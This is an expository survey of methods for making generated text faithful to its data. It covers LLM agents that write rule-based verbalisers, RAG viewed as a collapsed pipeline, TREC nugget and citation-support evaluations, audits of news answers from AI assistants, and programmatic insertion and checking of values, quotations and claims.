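The Test Engineer starts from a list of the database's relations, with one example triple for each. It writes sets of triples as test inputs, 50 at a time, until every relation appears in at least three tests. It also writes a text for each set, but only because the researchers found that this made the invented triples more plausible. The program doesn't have to match these texts.

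Next, the Software Architect designs the program as a list of functions, with the purpose, inputs and outputs of each. The Software Engineer writes the functions one at a time.

The Evaluator runs the finished program on the tests. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. If the program produces a text, a language model judges whether it states all the facts, adds nothing and reads fluently. The Evaluator stops after five failures to save time.

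The Code Analyst then reads the design, the code and the failed tests, and decides where the problem lies. If individual functions are at fault, the Software Engineer rewrites them. If the whole design is flawed, the Software Architect starts again. The loop ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds, or 10 for the more expensive GPT-4.1.

The researchers ran this process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. They built a separate program for each of 16 WebNLG categories. The programs got worse when the researchers replaced the Software Architect's designs with a fixed design written by a person.

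### Three triples through a program

A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and then polishes the sentence. Suppose a program for cars contains these rules:

| Relation | Wording in the code |
|---|---|
| production start year | "was first made in" + the object |
| assembly | "in" + the object, placed after "made" |
| production end year | "last produced in" + the object |

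The program groups the three triples about the Pontiac Rageous because they share a subject. It takes the wording for the start year, inserts "in Michigan" after "made", and joins the end year with "and". It then adds an article and a full stop and prints "The Pontiac Rageous was first made in Michigan in 1997 and last produced in 1997."

The program copies the name, the place and the years from the input, so it can't change 1997 to 1979 or mention a concept car. All the other words come from the code. If the rule for the end year used "last sold in" instead of "last produced in", the program would write the same unsupported claim about every car with an end year, and one test on any such car should reveal it.

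Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose another car was assembled in both Michigan and Ohio, and the program stores only one value for each relation. The second triple overwrites the first, so the text leaves out Michigan. If none of the tests includes a car with two assembly plants, the program passes them all. A programmer could fix this by storing a list of values, but only after someone notices the missing state.

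### One hundred texts checked by people

Six specialists in language processing examined texts for 100 random inputs from the WebNLG test set. They compared the programs written by GPT-4.1 with Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote its texts directly, and with BART, an older neural network trained on WebNLG. Minor unsupported statements included misspelled names. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem:

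| | Minor unsupported | Major unsupported | Omission | Poor language | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 2% |
| BART | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 8% |

No errors in 100 texts is an excellent result, but the programs may still make unsupported statements. If about 3% of their texts contained one, a sample of 100 would still show none about one time in twenty. The difference of five texts in major errors is also just short of statistical significance. The check does show fairly clearly that the programs kept names and values intact better than Llama did.

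Lango and Dušek also had Llama 3.3 judge the texts for the whole test set:

| | Texts with an addition | Texts with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written by GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Programs written by Qwen3 235B | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Programs written by Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B writing directly | 4.4% | 8.0% |

By this measure, GPT-4.1's programs omitted facts more often than Llama did, although the human check found no difference. They also omitted more facts on all three sets of GEM inputs. Qwen3's programs did better than Llama on both counts here, so using rules doesn't inevitably lead to omissions. Llama was better at writing texts itself than at writing programs, which suggests that the method needs a model good at coding.

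The judge may have made mistakes. On GEM's counterfactual facts, it found additions in 20.9% of Llama's texts, compared with 2.7% on true facts. But the figure for GPT-4.1's programs also doubled, from 3.4% to 6.9%, even though those programs apply the same rules to true and false facts. Either the judge flagged false statements more readily or the swapped values caused problems in the code, so part of Llama's increase may have the same explanation.

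The two software engineers later repaired the six texts with omissions without AI assistance, and a person confirmed that the new texts were complete. In the other exercise, they traced words to lines of code, and an answer counted as correct only if deleting the line removed the word from the text. The engineers found the code understandable, although it contained some unused parts. There is no comparable way to repair Llama. A developer can change its instructions, but has to test again whether the change helps and whether it affects other texts.

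The programs were also much faster, producing the texts for the test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. The 7 seconds don't include the time needed to write the programs, so the method best suits an organisation that has to produce many texts from the same kind of data.

### Limits of the comparison

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Llama. It was told only to write "a plain text description of this data" and output nothing else, not to include every fact and add no others, as the programs had to in every test. Llama 3.3 is also an old model. Kochelka and colleagues' large models, which were given both instructions, scored close to the maximum for faithfulness. Nobody seems to have compared these programs with a current model given equally clear instructions. Such a comparison would probably show a smaller gap in unsupported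 statements.

Each program also works only with the relations it was written for. If a car database gains a "designer" field, the program has no wording for it, whereas a language model would probably write an acceptable sentence at once. The agents can extend the program without new human-written texts, but someone has to run them again and check the result. A program can also fail on a familiar relation if the values look different, as some did when they crashed on dates in the GEM inputs. Such crashes are easier to detect than a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

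The most important limit comes from the task. The programs receive a few facts that someone has already chosen, and they must state every one to pass their tests. They have no rules for deciding which facts are unimportant, and that decision was the hardest part of writing a forecast or a nursing summary. Given the 628 records of a basketball game, a program built this way would try to report them all.

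## Answers written from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts from a document collection instead of a few chosen facts. The collection may hold millions of passages on many subjects, so nobody can list in advance what every answer must include.

### Search as content selection

Sivaprasad and colleagues match the parts of a RAG system to the stages of the classical pipeline. Their classical example is SumTime-Mousam, and they compare it with an imagined RAG system that suggests activities to suit the weather:

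| Stage | SumTime-Mousam | RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and ordering content | Segmentation picks the important readings, in order of time | Search finds and ranks descriptions of suitable activities |
| Choosing words and grouping facts | Rules choose "backing" or "by midnight" | The prompt sets the style, and the model chooses the words |
| Realisation | Rules produce the grammar | The model writes the text |

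Sivaprasad and colleagues call RAG a collapsed pipeline because the language model does the work of several stages at once. The search step restores some of the separation between stages, since developers can inspect the retrieved passages before the model writes. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that the comparison rests on earlier literature.

The comparison helps developers find faults. If an answer lacks a fact, a developer who has kept the retrieved passages can see whether the search missed it or the model left it out. Sivaprasad and colleagues recommend checking that the collection contains the necessary information, evaluating the search step separately, and testing how much the answer changes with the prompt.

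However, search selects content much more crudely than SumTime-Mousam does. It ranks passages by how well they match a query, not by how much they matter to the reader. If a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, a passage about the deadline for small legal claims may never mention deposits, so it could rank below ten passages that do, even though missing the deadline would cost the tenant the money. Weathernews could tune its error limits for people who unload boats, whereas a RAG system usually indexes its passages before anyone has asked a question, and the same index has to serve everyone.

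Sivaprasad and colleagues also describe retrieval as non-deterministic, which is a little misleading because many search systems return the same passages for the same query. The bigger problem is that search returns the closest matches even when none answers the question, and no one can look up a rule to see why a useful passage ranked too low.

Search also returns prose, whereas SumTime-Mousam's segmentation passed on individual readings. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, assessors rated a passage as relevant to a question about the influence of sport on society, although it came from a company that sells essays and advertised its services. A passage can also be out of date or wrong, like the data behind some automated news stories, and a simple range check won't catch a false claim in a paragraph. The model therefore has to select content again from the search results.

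A model can also add knowledge from its training. In a sample answer to the question about sport, Qwen3 32B wrote that Title IX, an American law against sex discrimination in education, had increased women's participation. It cited no passage for this. The statement is true and relevant, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether it came from the retrieved passages or from the model's training.

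### Two places to lose a fact

Because RAG selects content twice, it can lose a fact at either point. Suppose the tenant needs six facts. The search finds passages containing four of them, and the model uses three of those four. Then

recall = 4/6 × 3/4 = 1/2

The first fraction is the recall of the search, and the second is the share of the retrieved facts that the model used. If the model used every fact it received, overall recall would rise to 4/6, or 67%. If the search were perfect and the model still used the same share of the larger set of facts, overall recall would rise to 3/4, or 75%.

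A checker who sees only the retrieved passages would find the one fact the model left out but miss the two that were missing from the passages. The formula also assumes that the model adds nothing. If the model correctly supplied one of those two facts from its training, the tenant would receive four of the six facts, but the passages would support only three of them.

### Lists of essential facts

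In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began measuring the recall of answers with lists of "nuggets". A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from an answer. A good answer must contain all the nuggets marked "vital", while those marked "okay" are worth including but not essential. The lists resemble the checklists that researchers made for clinical notes.

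*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how TREC used nuggets in its 2024 RAG competition. The organisers took 301 questions from Bing's search logs, choosing ones that a single fact couldn't answer. Systems had to answer each in at most 400 words, using a collection of 113 million passages from web pages. Some teams ran their own search. In a separate task, the organisers gave every team the same 100 passages per question, which tests the writing separately from the search.

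One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. A "vital" nugget was that they sold slaves to European traders, and an "okay" one was that their actions had a lasting negative effect on Africa. Assessors took about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question, or about one hour when they edited a list drafted by GPT-4o.

Assessors then looked for the nuggets in 45 submissions' answers to 56 questions. About 60% of the nuggets were missing altogether. The word limit doesn't explain this, because the average list had only 14 nuggets of seven or eight words each. But about two-fifths of the nuggets were not vital, so some omissions were harmless.

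The lists can also be incomplete, because assessors drew the nuggets from passages that the competing systems had found. A fact that every system missed therefore doesn't count as an omission.

### Citations checked sentence by sentence

TREC also measures whether the cited passages support the answer, using a method described in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and gives the sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A sentence with no citation also gets 0.

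Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that fully supports it, the second cites one that partly supports it, and the third cites nothing. If full support scores 1 and partial support scores 0.5, the average is 1.5/2, or 75%, for the sentences with citations and 1.5/3, or 50%, for all three. TREC calls these averages weighted precision and weighted recall, but neither measures whether the answer leaves out facts.

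Cited passages often support only part of a sentence because models tend to add a general remark to a specific fact. In one example from 2025, a sentence mentioned Jackie Robinson's entry into major-league baseball and described racial inequality as a continuing concern. The cited passage supported only the first claim.

The scores measure whether a reader could verify an answer from its citations, so a low score doesn't mean that the answer is false. A true sentence gets 0 if the model cites nothing for it, or if only its second citation supports it.

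### Answers from the same passages

In 2025 the questions were longer, with two or three sentences covering several aspects of a subject. Assessors looked for nuggets in 20 submissions' answers to 22 questions, and checked citations for 17 questions. The table shows all six of those submissions that used the organisers' passages, along with the two most complete ones that ran their own search:

| Submission | Passages | Vital nuggets fully stated | Aspects covered | Citation support, all sentences |
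|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | own search | 39% | 70% | 36% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | own search | 37% | 65% | 37% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | supplied | 29% | 57% | 48% |
| IDACCSabstrct-gpt4-1 | supplied | 24% | 54% | 35% |
| wingii-v3-gpt | supplied | 21% | 40% | 58% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | supplied | 19% | 40% | 79% |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | supplied | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| no-llm-refined | supplied | 6% | 16% | 84% |

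An answer covers an aspect if it fully states at least one nugget about it. Even the most complete submission, which covered 70% of the aspects, omitted most of the vital facts.

The submission with the best citations was by far the least complete. Its answers contained only 6% of the vital facts, so they are of little use. Its name suggests that it copied sentences from the passages instead of having a language model write new ones, which would make good citations easy, although Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe how it worked. Among the six submissions with the same passages, the more complete ones generally had weaker citations. But IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 did better than IDACCSabstrct-gpt4-1 on both measures, so the trade-off isn't strict.

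Other results suggest that better search doesn't necessarily produce more complete answers. One group, UTokyo, submitted three versions of its answers, one based on the supplied passages and two on its own searches. A language model checked them for the nuggets, and they scored 48%, 49% and 47%. One of the group's search methods had come first in the competition's separate ranking of search systems, well ahead of the organisers' own search. The names of the submissions suggest that the 49% version used this method. If so, more relevant passages added almost no vital facts to the answers. The model writing the answers may have left the extra facts out, or the passages may have matched the question better without containing more of what the reader needed.

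Giving a model more passages can make its citations worse. The organisers submitted two sets of answers that, judging by their names, came from the same Qwen3 model, one given 20 passages and the other 50. With 50 passages, the share of vital nuggets rose only from 45% to 47%, again as matched by a language model. Assessors found that average support for sentences with citations fell from 51% to 34%.

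Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the competition, but a stronger model may not be enough. The same automatic matching found 47% of the vital nuggets in a submission that apparently used GPT-5, about the same share as for the Qwen3 model with 50 passages.

### Human and automatic assessors

Human assessment is too slow for most developers, so both competitions also tested language models as assessors. Pradeep and colleagues compared the rankings from models and human assessors using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and checked the answers for them, τ was 0.89 against assessors who had edited drafted lists and 0.73 against those who had written their own, which means the rankings agreed on about 94% and 86% of pairs.

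Agreement was much lower on individual questions. GPT-4o's average τ with assessors who had edited the lists was 0.49, which means they ordered about 75% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by guessing. The average rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o used the edited lists and only had to find the nuggets. The automatic method is therefore good enough for choosing between systems, but unreliable for finding what went wrong in a particular answer.

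The scores also depend on the judge. In 2024 GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors. With the edited lists, it marked 27% of the nuggets as fully present, while the assessors marked 36%. In 2025 the judge was GPT-4.1, which gave all 20 submissions higher scores than the assessors did. It gave Kun-Third 48%, for example, compared with the assessors' 39%. A rise in automatic scores between the two years could therefore come from the change of judge rather than from better submissions.

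People and models also disagreed about whether citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentences. On another 4,165 sentences, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, they agreed on 72%. Seeing the label may have helped the assessors notice support they would have missed, or it may have biased them toward GPT-4o's answer.

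Another person then rechecked 537 of the disagreements without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with GPT-4o in about half the cases and with the original assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a long passage, while GPT-4o sometimes labelled a sentence as partially supported when it only shared a theme with its passage. The recheck suggests that GPT-4o was at least as reliable as the assessors, but it relied on one person's judgement and couldn't reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors had both made.

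### Audits of AI assistants

TREC tests research systems on a fixed collection. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC instead tested products that millions of people use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible, then rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. These are the shares with significant problems:

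| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included missing sources and claims that the cited page didn't support. 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, and 14% omitted important context. Gemini had a large effect on the totals. Without it, 34% of answers would have had a significant problem and 18% a significant sourcing problem.

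One of Gemini's answers combined several faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented material from a satirical radio segment as fact and added words to a quotation from the segment. A program that copied the quotation from the transcript would not have changed it. The link in Gemini's answer led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

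The journalists were judging how assistants used their own employers' work, so they may have been stricter than ordinary readers. But anyone can check whether a link leads to the right page. The assistants seem to have improved. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept rising, so an article could be correct when published but wrong by the time an assistant retrieved it.

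The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025. A newer test, by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, measured how chatbots and search engines handle false claims. The testers put 30 questions based on such claims to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the sourcing problems have gone, because a chatbot can reject a false claim and still link to the wrong page.

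Many readers wouldn't notice a bad link. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

### Supporting passages and passages used

A correct citation may not show where an answer came from. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it. This is stricter than calling a text faithful, which requires only support. Some systems write the answer first and search for citations afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense.

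Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, on questions people had asked that could be answered from Wikipedia. The model received five passages for each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase. A short phrase without context isn't evidence for a statement, so a new citation suggests that the model was matching words.

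| Where the researchers added the phrase | Altered passages that the model cited |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time.

The experiment shows that adding a few words to a passage can lead the model to cite it, especially if the passage is on the right subject. But Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from passages they had altered to attract citations, so it doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. They also don't report how often the model would have cited the same passages in a second run without the added words. And the model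 could have taken its answer from a good passage and cited the altered one as well, so a misplaced citation doesn't prove that the answer came from training. Wallat and colleagues call for tests on more models.

They also suggest, but didn't run, a more direct test: changing the relevant fact in the cited passage to see whether the answer changes. Luo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with misleading documents, and its results suggest that retrieved text often determines what a model writes.

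A reader can verify a statement with any passage that supports it, whether or not the model used that passage. The people who maintain the system also need to know whether its answers depend on the documents. If a housing charity corrects a deadline in its documents, its chatbot should give tenants the new date, just as SumTime-Mousam's drafts changed with the data. A model that had been answering from its training might keep giving the old deadline, even though every citation had looked correct until then.

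### The price of coverage

Rule-based systems never attempted a task as broad as RAG's, so it may seem unfair to judge RAG by their standards. TREC's questions ranged from the slave trade to the effect of Taylor Swift's age on her relationships, and no team could have written rules for them all. For people with such questions, an answer with 39% of the vital facts may well be more useful than a list of search results to read through, as long as they know the answer is incomplete.

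This is a good defence of RAG for open questions, but it doesn't excuse all the errors. The four assistants in the EBU study answered the same questions, and Gemini had significant sourcing problems almost five times as often as Perplexity, so Gemini's higher error rate wasn't an unavoidable result of answering a wide range of questions. Developers can also recover some control without narrowing that range. For example, ordinary code can find every sentence without a citation, although it can't tell whether the citations on the other sentences are good.

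Many RAG systems also answer a much narrower range of questions than a search engine does. Tenants probably ask a housing charity about deposits every day. Its staff could list the six essential facts once, add a rule that always gives the model the passage about the deadline, and check the answers against the list. Writing each list would take 1 to 2.5 hours at the pace of TREC's assessors. That is far too long to spend on every query a search engine receives, but practical for the fifty questions tenants ask most often.

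## Inserting values and quotations by program

Some errors in RAG answers are copying errors, such as the words Gemini added to a quotation from a French radio programme. Developers can prevent these errors by having the model write the sentence with a placeholder that identifies the value or passage. Ordinary code then replaces the placeholder with text copied from the source.

### Templates and placeholders

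The method developed from templates. *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) gives the example "[train] is leaving [town] now", with two gaps that a program fills from a table. The program may use this template only when the departure time is close to the present. GoalGetter, which wrote Dutch football reports, had a condition for every template. It could use one of its goal templates only after it had reported the result, and only for the first goal it had not yet reported.

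In the 2010s, researchers trained neural dialogue systems to write their own templates by replacing the values in the training texts with placeholders. A program then filled the placeholders in the network's output from a database, as *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016) describes. But a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a hotel allows dogs, has no value to insert, because the wording of the whole sentence expresses it. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) reports that such facts often led to errors.

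### References instead of values

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) have a general-purpose language model write a new template for every text. The model receives data with named fields and refers to a field by putting its name in double braces. Suppose a company's revenue was 40 million in 2023 and 50 million in 2024. The model might write:

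`Revenue rose from {{ revenue_2023 }} million to {{ revenue_2024 }} million, an increase of {{ (revenue_2024 - revenue_2023) / revenue_2023 * 100 }}%.`

An ordinary template program looks up the two fields, calculates (50 − 40) / 40 × 100 = 25, and prints "Revenue rose from 40 million to 50 million, an increase of 25%." The model writes none of the three numbers. A reader who moves the cursor over a number can see which field it came from. If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", which looks bad but is safer than a plausible wrong number.

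Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tried an indirect version, in which GPT-4 first writes ordinary text and then converts it into text with references. This takes about twice as many tokens. They measured text quality mainly by similarity to reference texts. These are GPT-4's BLEU scores when its instructions included one or two examples:

| | Ordinary writing | References | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
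| Short biographies | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball reports | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

References seem to have raised BLEU scores slightly for biographies and lowered them slightly for basketball reports. BLEU is a poor measure of fluency, so these small changes are only weak evidence that readers wouldn't notice a difference. At most 4% of the texts in any test contained a broken reference. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had more trouble with 32 questions about company finances, where its share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66%.

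In a check of 20 basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. The researchers also tried searching finished texts for each value and linking it to any field that contained it. Only 35–46% of those links were right, presumably because many players in a game have the same number of rebounds or assists.

To find out whether references help readers, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check four basketball reports each, two with visible references and two without. Some reports contained a planted error, a reference to the wrong field with a value at most two away from the correct one. When people could see the references, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no more accurate. They were also no better at finding the planted errors, even though the cursor would have shown them the wrong field.

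### Numbers checked before display

Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a method developed at the World Bank in which the model writes the number itself, but code checks it before the reader sees it. A search of the database returns records, each with an identifier, an indicator, a country, a year, a value and a unit. The model has to put every number it takes from a record inside a tag with that record's identifier. The checker then looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the tag.

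The developer decides how closely a number in the text must match its source value. The checker can require the exact value, allow rounding, accept equivalent forms such as "5K" for 5,000, or allow a small margin if the text includes a word like "about". Numbers that pass appear with a mark, those that fail with a warning, and those without a tag with neither. The World Bank advises readers to treat untagged numbers cautiously.

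In Solatorio's example, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The record contains 5.69201612823412 and the model writes 5.69%. The checker requires an exact match, so it attaches a warning to what most people would consider sensible rounding. But the model also writes that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, and the record doesn't identify the figure as a projection. The checker doesn't examine those words, so if the policy had allowed rounding, the whole sentence would have appeared marked as verified.

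The rounding rule is also flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the developer allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% would pass against a recorded 5.7%, since both round to 6. Comparing the displayed number with the rounded record would fix this.

Solatorio proves that a number can't get the mark unless it matches a record. This follows from how the checker works, so it holds no matter how unreliable the model is. However, the checker compares only the value and its unit. If the model put the Philippine figure in a sentence about Vietnam, the figure would still get the mark, and readers would have to open the record to discover the mistake.

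The method doesn't yet cover calculated values. In the revenue example, it could verify 40 and 50 but not 25%, unless the developer had calculated the change in code beforehand and stored it as another record. The method also depends on the model using the tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models did so reasonably often, but reports no error rates.

### Exact passages from documents

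Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar feature for quotations. A developer sends Claude one or more documents, and either software divides them into sentences or the developer divides them another way, for example into the rows of a list. As the model writes, it adds pointers to the sentences that support each claim. Software converts the pointers into positions in the document and copies out the text. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the model answers that the sky is blue, the answer comes with the second sentence and its position, characters 20 to 36.

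In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic describes citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", which means that the cited passage exists and has the wording shown. The feature can cost less than asking the model to write out quotations, because Anthropic doesn't charge for the copied text as output. In the company's own tests, models using the feature were much more likely to cite the most relevant passages than models only instructed to quote, but the documentation gives no figures.

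The model still writes the claim itself as free text, so it could write that the sky is green and attach the exact sentence "The sky is blue." The code that copies the passage doesn't check whether it supports the claim, which is the question TREC's assessors judged. The model may also leave out citations. The current documentation warns that it may give few or none if the developer asks only for JSON. It also says that developers who extract a list of fields should check each one for a value and a citation, because the feature guarantees neither.

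Stricter systems restrict what the model can write. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lets the model, while it is quoting evidence, choose only words that continue an unbroken passage from the document. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers with exact extracts from them. Misquotation is then impossible, but an extract can still mislead if the next sentence in the paper withdraws or limits the claim. The main difficulty is choosing the extracts, and in *ACL-Verbatim* a small model trained for that task chose them better than much larger language models.

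### Correct values in false sentences

Insertion by program guarantees that a value or passage is copied correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the sentence around it is right, or that the model chose the right values. Suppose the table also shows that the company made a profit of 3 million in 2023 and a loss of 6 million in 2024. Code could insert or calculate every number in these sentences without error:

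| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| Revenue was 50 million in 2023. | The figure is for 2024 |
| Revenue rose by 20%. | The model's formula divides by 50 instead of 40 |
| Revenue rose to 50 million because of higher prices. | The table doesn't give a cause |
| Revenue rose by 25% to 50 million. | The text leaves out the loss |

If the 2023 figure had been 49 million, "Revenue soared from 49 million to 50 million" would also pass, although the rise is only 2%. Omitting the loss is a problem of recall, since every word of the sentence that omits it is true. The other mistakes lower precision.

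Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, studied the first kind of mistake in financial reports. They had GPT-4.1-mini choose two figures for each calculation and cite the place where each one appears. Of 192 calculations, 27 gave the right answer but cited evidence for something else, such as another year. A simple check caught all 27 because the quoted text or number didn't match the cited place. Code that inserted the values from those places would presumably have printed a wrong number in many of these cases. The check also rejected 33 calculations with valid citations.

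Comparing numbers cannot catch a citation to the wrong cell if both cells contain the same number. In a table of share returns that Xu and colleagues used, for example, an index stands at 191 in both 2010 and 2011. They tested whether Jev, a model that estimates the probability that evidence supports a claim, could distinguish such cells. On 36 new pages, it accepted only two of 15 wrong citations, but it also rejected 25 of 53 valid ones.

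Better design can prevent some of these mistakes. If code inserts "50 million in 2024" as a single unit, the model can't give the wrong year for that figure. Code could also choose the verb based on the size of the change, much as SumTime-Mousam always used "easing" for a falling wind. The train template by Van Deemter and colleagues had a similar rule, which set when to use the word "now". A language model that writes a template includes gaps to fill but no such rules.

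### Fixing the claim first

*Provenance Before Prose*, by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), measures how much these extra rules add. In one design they compared, the model chooses values for the slots of a template and code prints the sentences. In another, called claim-locked reporting, code first builds a list of permitted claims. Each claim includes its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state it. Code then prints the numbers, and the model writes only short linking passages.

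The researchers used two recent models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write reports on brain scans and short summaries of clinical trials. They ran each task repeatedly and measured how far the numbers in the resulting texts overlapped. For the trials, people also checked 120 texts per design for reversed results, such as an increase reported as a decrease:

| | Overlap of numbers, brain scans | Overlap of numbers, trials | Results reversed, trials |
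|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Free writing, then a check by the model | 15.2% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Model fills the slots of a template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 14.3% |
| Claims fixed by code | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |

The overlap measures consistency, not accuracy, since a program that printed the same wrong number every time would score 100%. Near-perfect scores for fixed claims are unsurprising because code controls the numbers. The reversal counts are more informative, at 17 for the template and 14 for free writing. Printing the values by program did not reduce the number of times the model got the direction wrong.

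The template also differs from symbolic references in that the model seems to have supplied the values itself instead of pointing to them. This may explain why about 2.5% of the trial summaries written with the template still contained invented statistical results, compared with 5.9% of those written freely and none of those where code fixed the claims.

One of the brain-scan reports shows how a correct number can mislead. In the scans, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After the analysis accounted for each person's body mass index, only eight differences remained. If a model puts 10,041 in a slot, a reader would probably take it as evidence that being obese has an effect separate from that of body mass index. Claim-locked reporting puts both counts in one claim, so the text can't include the first without the second. The company's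 rising revenue and its loss could be joined in the same way.

People have to write these rules for each subject, as the builders of BT-Nurse did. Fan and colleagues needed a format for the claims, a list of typical risks and rules for handling each risk. Their test also included only trials with clear increases or decreases, so it doesn't show how well the method handles a trial that found no difference.

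### Copying, calculating and choosing

Copying numbers may cause fewer errors than the analysis that comes before it. Cheng, Han and Sun (2026), in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, tested a program that writes short comments on people's sleep. Code compares each night's measurements with the person's average, chooses which one to mention, and decides which possible causes, such as alcohol, the person's log supports. A language model then words the result and writes the numbers itself. Across six models and 280 nights, 0.7% of the numbers were wrong on average. When the models did all the work from a single prompt containing the data, the rules and some examples, the average was about 24%.

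The researchers then gave the models one of the code's tasks at a time:

| Task given to the model | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Comparing measurements | 16.9% of numbers wrong |
| Choosing what to mention | 65.8% of choices broke the selection rule |
| Deciding on causes | 24.5% of texts gave a cause without support in the log |

Inserting values by program would not have prevented the errors in the last two rows. When the models chose what to mention, their numbers stayed almost as accurate as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model in the test, gave unsupported causes in 43.6% of its texts when it had to choose the causes itself.

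Cheng and colleagues work for Eight Sleep, a sleep technology company. They counted a choice as wrong if it broke the application's rule, which may not be the best rule for the user. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in comparing measurements. The 0.7% error rate suggests that models rarely miscopy a few numbers that code has prepared for them. Inserting the numbers by program removes that remaining error, but most of the improvement came from having code do the calculations and choose the content.

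### Insertion compared with later checking

A developer can instead let the model write freely and check the text afterwards. Fan and colleagues measured what the designs cost per brain-scan report when DeepSeek was the writer:

| | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 5,432 | 112 |
| Free writing, then a check by the model | 16,687 | 295 |
| Model fills the slots of a template | 7,069 | 124 |
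| Claims fixed by code | 4,209 | 77 |

Checking took a lot of computation because the model had to read and rewrite its own draft. A check by code, like Solatorio's, adds almost none. The figures exclude the time people spend writing the rules for claims.

Checking text after it is generated covers more than insertion, which protects only facts stored in a field or stated in a passage. A checker can examine any statement, including one about causes, but checkers make mistakes too. *FinGround* (2026) splits financial answers into single claims, checks each one and rewrites those that fail. Its detector reached an F1 of 91.4% overall and 88.1% on numerical claims, where it did worst. After the rewriting, an average of 4.1% of the output was still unsupported.

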